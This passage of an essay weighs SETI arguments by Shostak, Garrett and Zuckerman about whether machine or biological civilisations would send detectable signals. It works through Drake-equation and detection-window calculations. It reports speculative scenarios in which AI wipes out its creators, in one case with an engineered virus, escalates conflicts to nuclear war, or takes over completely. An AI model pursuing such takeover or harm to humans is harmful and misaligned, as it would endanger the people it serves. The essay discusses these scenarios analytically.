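John Elliott, a SETI researcher at Leeds Metropolitan University, was supportive when the BBC asked him about Shostak's argument. He said that Shostak was giving firmer support to a fairly common feeling among SETI researchers, and that our own technology is probably a good guide to how others would have progressed. He called what they are searching for "an evolutionary moving target". But he also defended the older searches, saying "you have to start somewhere", and BBC News doesn't quote him on whether machines outnumber their makers. He and Shostak agreed that a message from machines might be harder to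 find and decode.

### What if AI ends the machines too?

Michael Garrett, director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, accepts the short interval but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Shostak. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he suggests that AI usually destroys the societies that build it. A "great filter" is an obstacle that stops almost every civilisation from developing further, which would explain why we don't see any.

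Garrett describes two ways this could happen. Rival groups could give AI control of their weapons, and its rapid decisions could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war that nobody intended. Or a superintelligent AI could get rid of its makers, for instance with an engineered virus, because it decides they use too much energy and space. Settling other planets would give a society some protection, but he expects that to take many decades or even centuries, while superintelligence may arrive within a few decades. He therefore puts the communicating lifetime *L* at 100 to 200 years.

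He then puts this into the Drake equation. The astronomical terms multiply to about 0.1 a year. For the fractions of planets that develop life, intelligence and technology, he uses 0.1 altogether, which he says is an optimistic figure that many biologists would put far lower. That gives:

$$N \approx 0.01 \times L$$

If one new society appears in the galaxy every century and each lasts 100 to 200 years, only one or two are transmitting at any time, so it's no surprise that we haven't heard them. Garrett thinks astronomers would need radio telescopes that watch almost the entire sky at once to detect one.

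Of Garrett's two disasters, a nuclear war might destroy the machines along with their makers, but an AI that killed its makers would still exist and might send radio signals. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises this objection: if the 100 to 200 years apply only to biological civilisations, the fate of the machines remains an open question. Garrett agrees that machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. He answers that nobody has seen signs of civilisations that span many stars, so they must be extremely rare or absent.

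That answer is reasonable, but it requires that very few societies have machines that survive and transmit. Suppose the biological phase lasts 150 years and surviving machines transmit for a million. Machine societies would then outnumber biological ones among those transmitting, unless fewer than about one society in 6,700 had such machines. If even one in a hundred did, Garrett's rate would imply about 100 machine societies transmitting at once, against one or two biological ones.

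Even if a filter stopped 99 societies out of 100, Shostak would still be right about who is transmitting. So Garrett has to believe that AI almost never leaves lasting machines behind. His paper argues much better for the danger of AI than for this stronger claim.

### The window that closes

Garrett's second reply doesn't need anybody to die. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, his 2025 paper, societies may last for ages and still be detectable only briefly, because they move on to technology that our instruments can't pick up. He calculates the detection window, *τ*, like this:

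$$\tau = \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln\left(\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}\right)$$

*K* stands for a society's level of technology, which he assumes grows exponentially. *K*<sub>min</sub> is the level at which its signals become strong enough for us to detect, and *K*<sub>max</sub> is the level beyond which it uses methods we can't detect. *α* is the yearly growth rate, equal to ln 2 divided by the doubling time.

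Garrett assumes that technology improves a millionfold between the two levels. He calls this a reasonable estimate of how far a technology advances before it becomes obsolete, but he doesn't derive it. A millionfold improvement is almost exactly twenty doublings, so the window is twenty times the doubling time.

| Growth | Doubling time | *α* per year | Detection window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 years | 0.007 | About 2,000 years |
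| Moderate | 25 years | 0.03 | About 500 years |
| Rapid | 5 years | 0.14 | About 100 years |
| Driven by superintelligent machines | 1 year or less | 0.7 or more | About 20 years or less |

This calculation has the same form as the one for when a computer will match a brain, so the guess of a millionfold matters much less than the doubling time. Replacing a million with 10<sup>15</sup> raises the number of doublings from twenty to fifty and makes the window two and a half times as long. Garrett takes the slow and moderate doubling times from the inventor Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how fast human knowledge was growing around 1900 and 1950. It isn't clear how anyone would measure that growth, or why radio transmitters should change at the same rate.

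Earth does show something like the pattern, though. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, a shorter version of the argument, says that from about 1930 to 1990 most of the radio leaving Earth came from a few powerful broadcasting stations, whose narrowband signals are the kind SETI searches target. Since then it has come mainly from many weak digital devices that spread their signals over a broad band. The period of mostly narrowband leakage lasted about sixty years, and we ended it ourselves, without thinking machines.

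If Garrett is right, a detectable signal is much more likely to be biological. With *B* at 100 years and *M* at 20, the biological share is 83 per cent even if every society's machines transmit. Shostak and Garrett could agree that most intelligence is machine intelligence and still expect different senders, because we can't detect what Garrett's machines do for most of their existence.

He also notes that a search would tend to find the societies that are slowest to build thinking machines. A society with a window of 2,000 years is as likely to turn up as twenty societies with windows of 100 years combined.

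The argument is weakest where it assumes that advanced societies give up detectable radio. That is convincing for leakage, which is wasted energy, but less so for deliberate beacons. Garrett himself says in the 2025 paper that narrow signals save energy at any level of technology, and that an advanced AI might build far more powerful beacons than we could. He also allows for automatic beacons that keep running for millennia, though he thinks we might have detected those already.

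A few such beacons would undermine his result. If every society has a window of 100 years, and one society in 10,000 leaves a beacon that runs for a million years, then half of the detectable signals come from beacons. The formula is therefore almost no help in estimating deliberate signals, though it is useful for accidental ones.

We also can't use the silence to tell Garrett's two explanations apart, because both give one or two societies transmitting by radio. In the 2024 paper the others have died out after a lifetime of 100 to 200 years, and in the 2025 paper they have switched from radio to something better after a window of the same length.

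Another kind of search might separate them. Garrett recommends looking for waste heat from enormous structures, because anything that uses energy must give off heat, however it communicates. Such a search could find machines that never transmit, so it wouldn't depend on *p*. It would find only machines that use energy on a huge scale, and searches so far haven't found any.

### A loud transmitter near an old star

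Ben Zuckerman, an astronomer at UCLA, carried out an early radio search in the 1970s. In *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, published in April 2026, he assumes, contrary to Garrett, that a nearby society badly wants to be heard, and asks what it would do.

He thinks the society would first use large space telescopes to choose which planets to signal. Within about 650 light-years there are some 200,000 single stars that are roughly like the Sun and old enough for technology to have developed around them. About 60,000 of them should have a rocky planet at a suitable temperature. If a tenth of those planets have life, and a tenth of those have both land and sea, only 600 are worth signalling. The society could aim a separate transmitter at each of the 600 and leave it running.

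Each transmitter would need 60 megawatts, which a square solar collector 200 metres on a side could supply from an orbit fairly close to the home star. Free sunlight largely removes the concern about powering long-lived signals, although somebody or something would have to maintain the equipment. The beam would be wide enough to cover Earth's entire orbit. Even in a receiver with channels two million hertz wide, the signal would be about ten times as bright as the Crab Nebula, one of the strongest radio sources in the sky.

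Ordinary radio surveys, made for other purposes, would have picked up such a signal without narrow channels, and none has detected any old star like the Sun. Zuckerman doesn't yet conclude that nobody is there, because those surveys cover only a small part of the radio band, and a society might prefer infrared or visible light. The result also wouldn't apply to societies that are hiding or don't care.

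Zuckerman calls AI a "wild card" and gives three possibilities. AI could remain the helper of a biological species that stays in control, the two could develop side by side with the interests of both counting, or AI could take over completely. Shostak assumes the third. Zuckerman thinks interest in other civilisations might survive even then, if the makers managed to build a conscious AI with emotions such as curiosity.

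This comes closer than anything in Shostak's talks to explaining that *p* depends on whether machines have a motive for transmitting. But Zuckerman states only a condition and gives no probability that machines would be curious, and curiosity may not need consciousness. A machine could search for other civilisations because its makers told it to and nobody cancelled the order.

Zuckerman and Shostak differ most sharply over where to look. Zuckerman targets old stars like the Sun because he assumes that societies transmit from where they evolved. His method also suits those stars, which are so faint at radio wavelengths that any strong signal would stand out. It would work badly in most of the places Shostak suggests, because many neutron stars, hot stars and black holes with gas around them are natural radio sources. A broadband survey could record a transmitter there without anyone noticing.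 Observers would need the narrow channels of traditional SETI to distinguish it.

Zuckerman's paper is also relevant to the machines' travels. He calculates that about two million old, Sun-like stars have passed within 100 light-years of Earth in the past two billion years. Throughout that time, a good telescope could have detected oxygen in Earth's air, a sign of life. A probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light could have made the trip in 10,000 years. Since nobody has found one in orbit around Earth, he suggests that the galaxy has at most about 10,000 civilisations that want to communicate.

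At Garrett's rate of one new society a century, the first row of the table gives about 1,000 machine societies transmitting and three biological ones. That is well within Zuckerman's limit if the machines mostly stay at home. His limit is much harder to reconcile with Shostak's "winner take all" galaxy, in which the first machines have had billions of years to reach us. Those machines would have to be uninterested in a living planet, or already here and very quiet.
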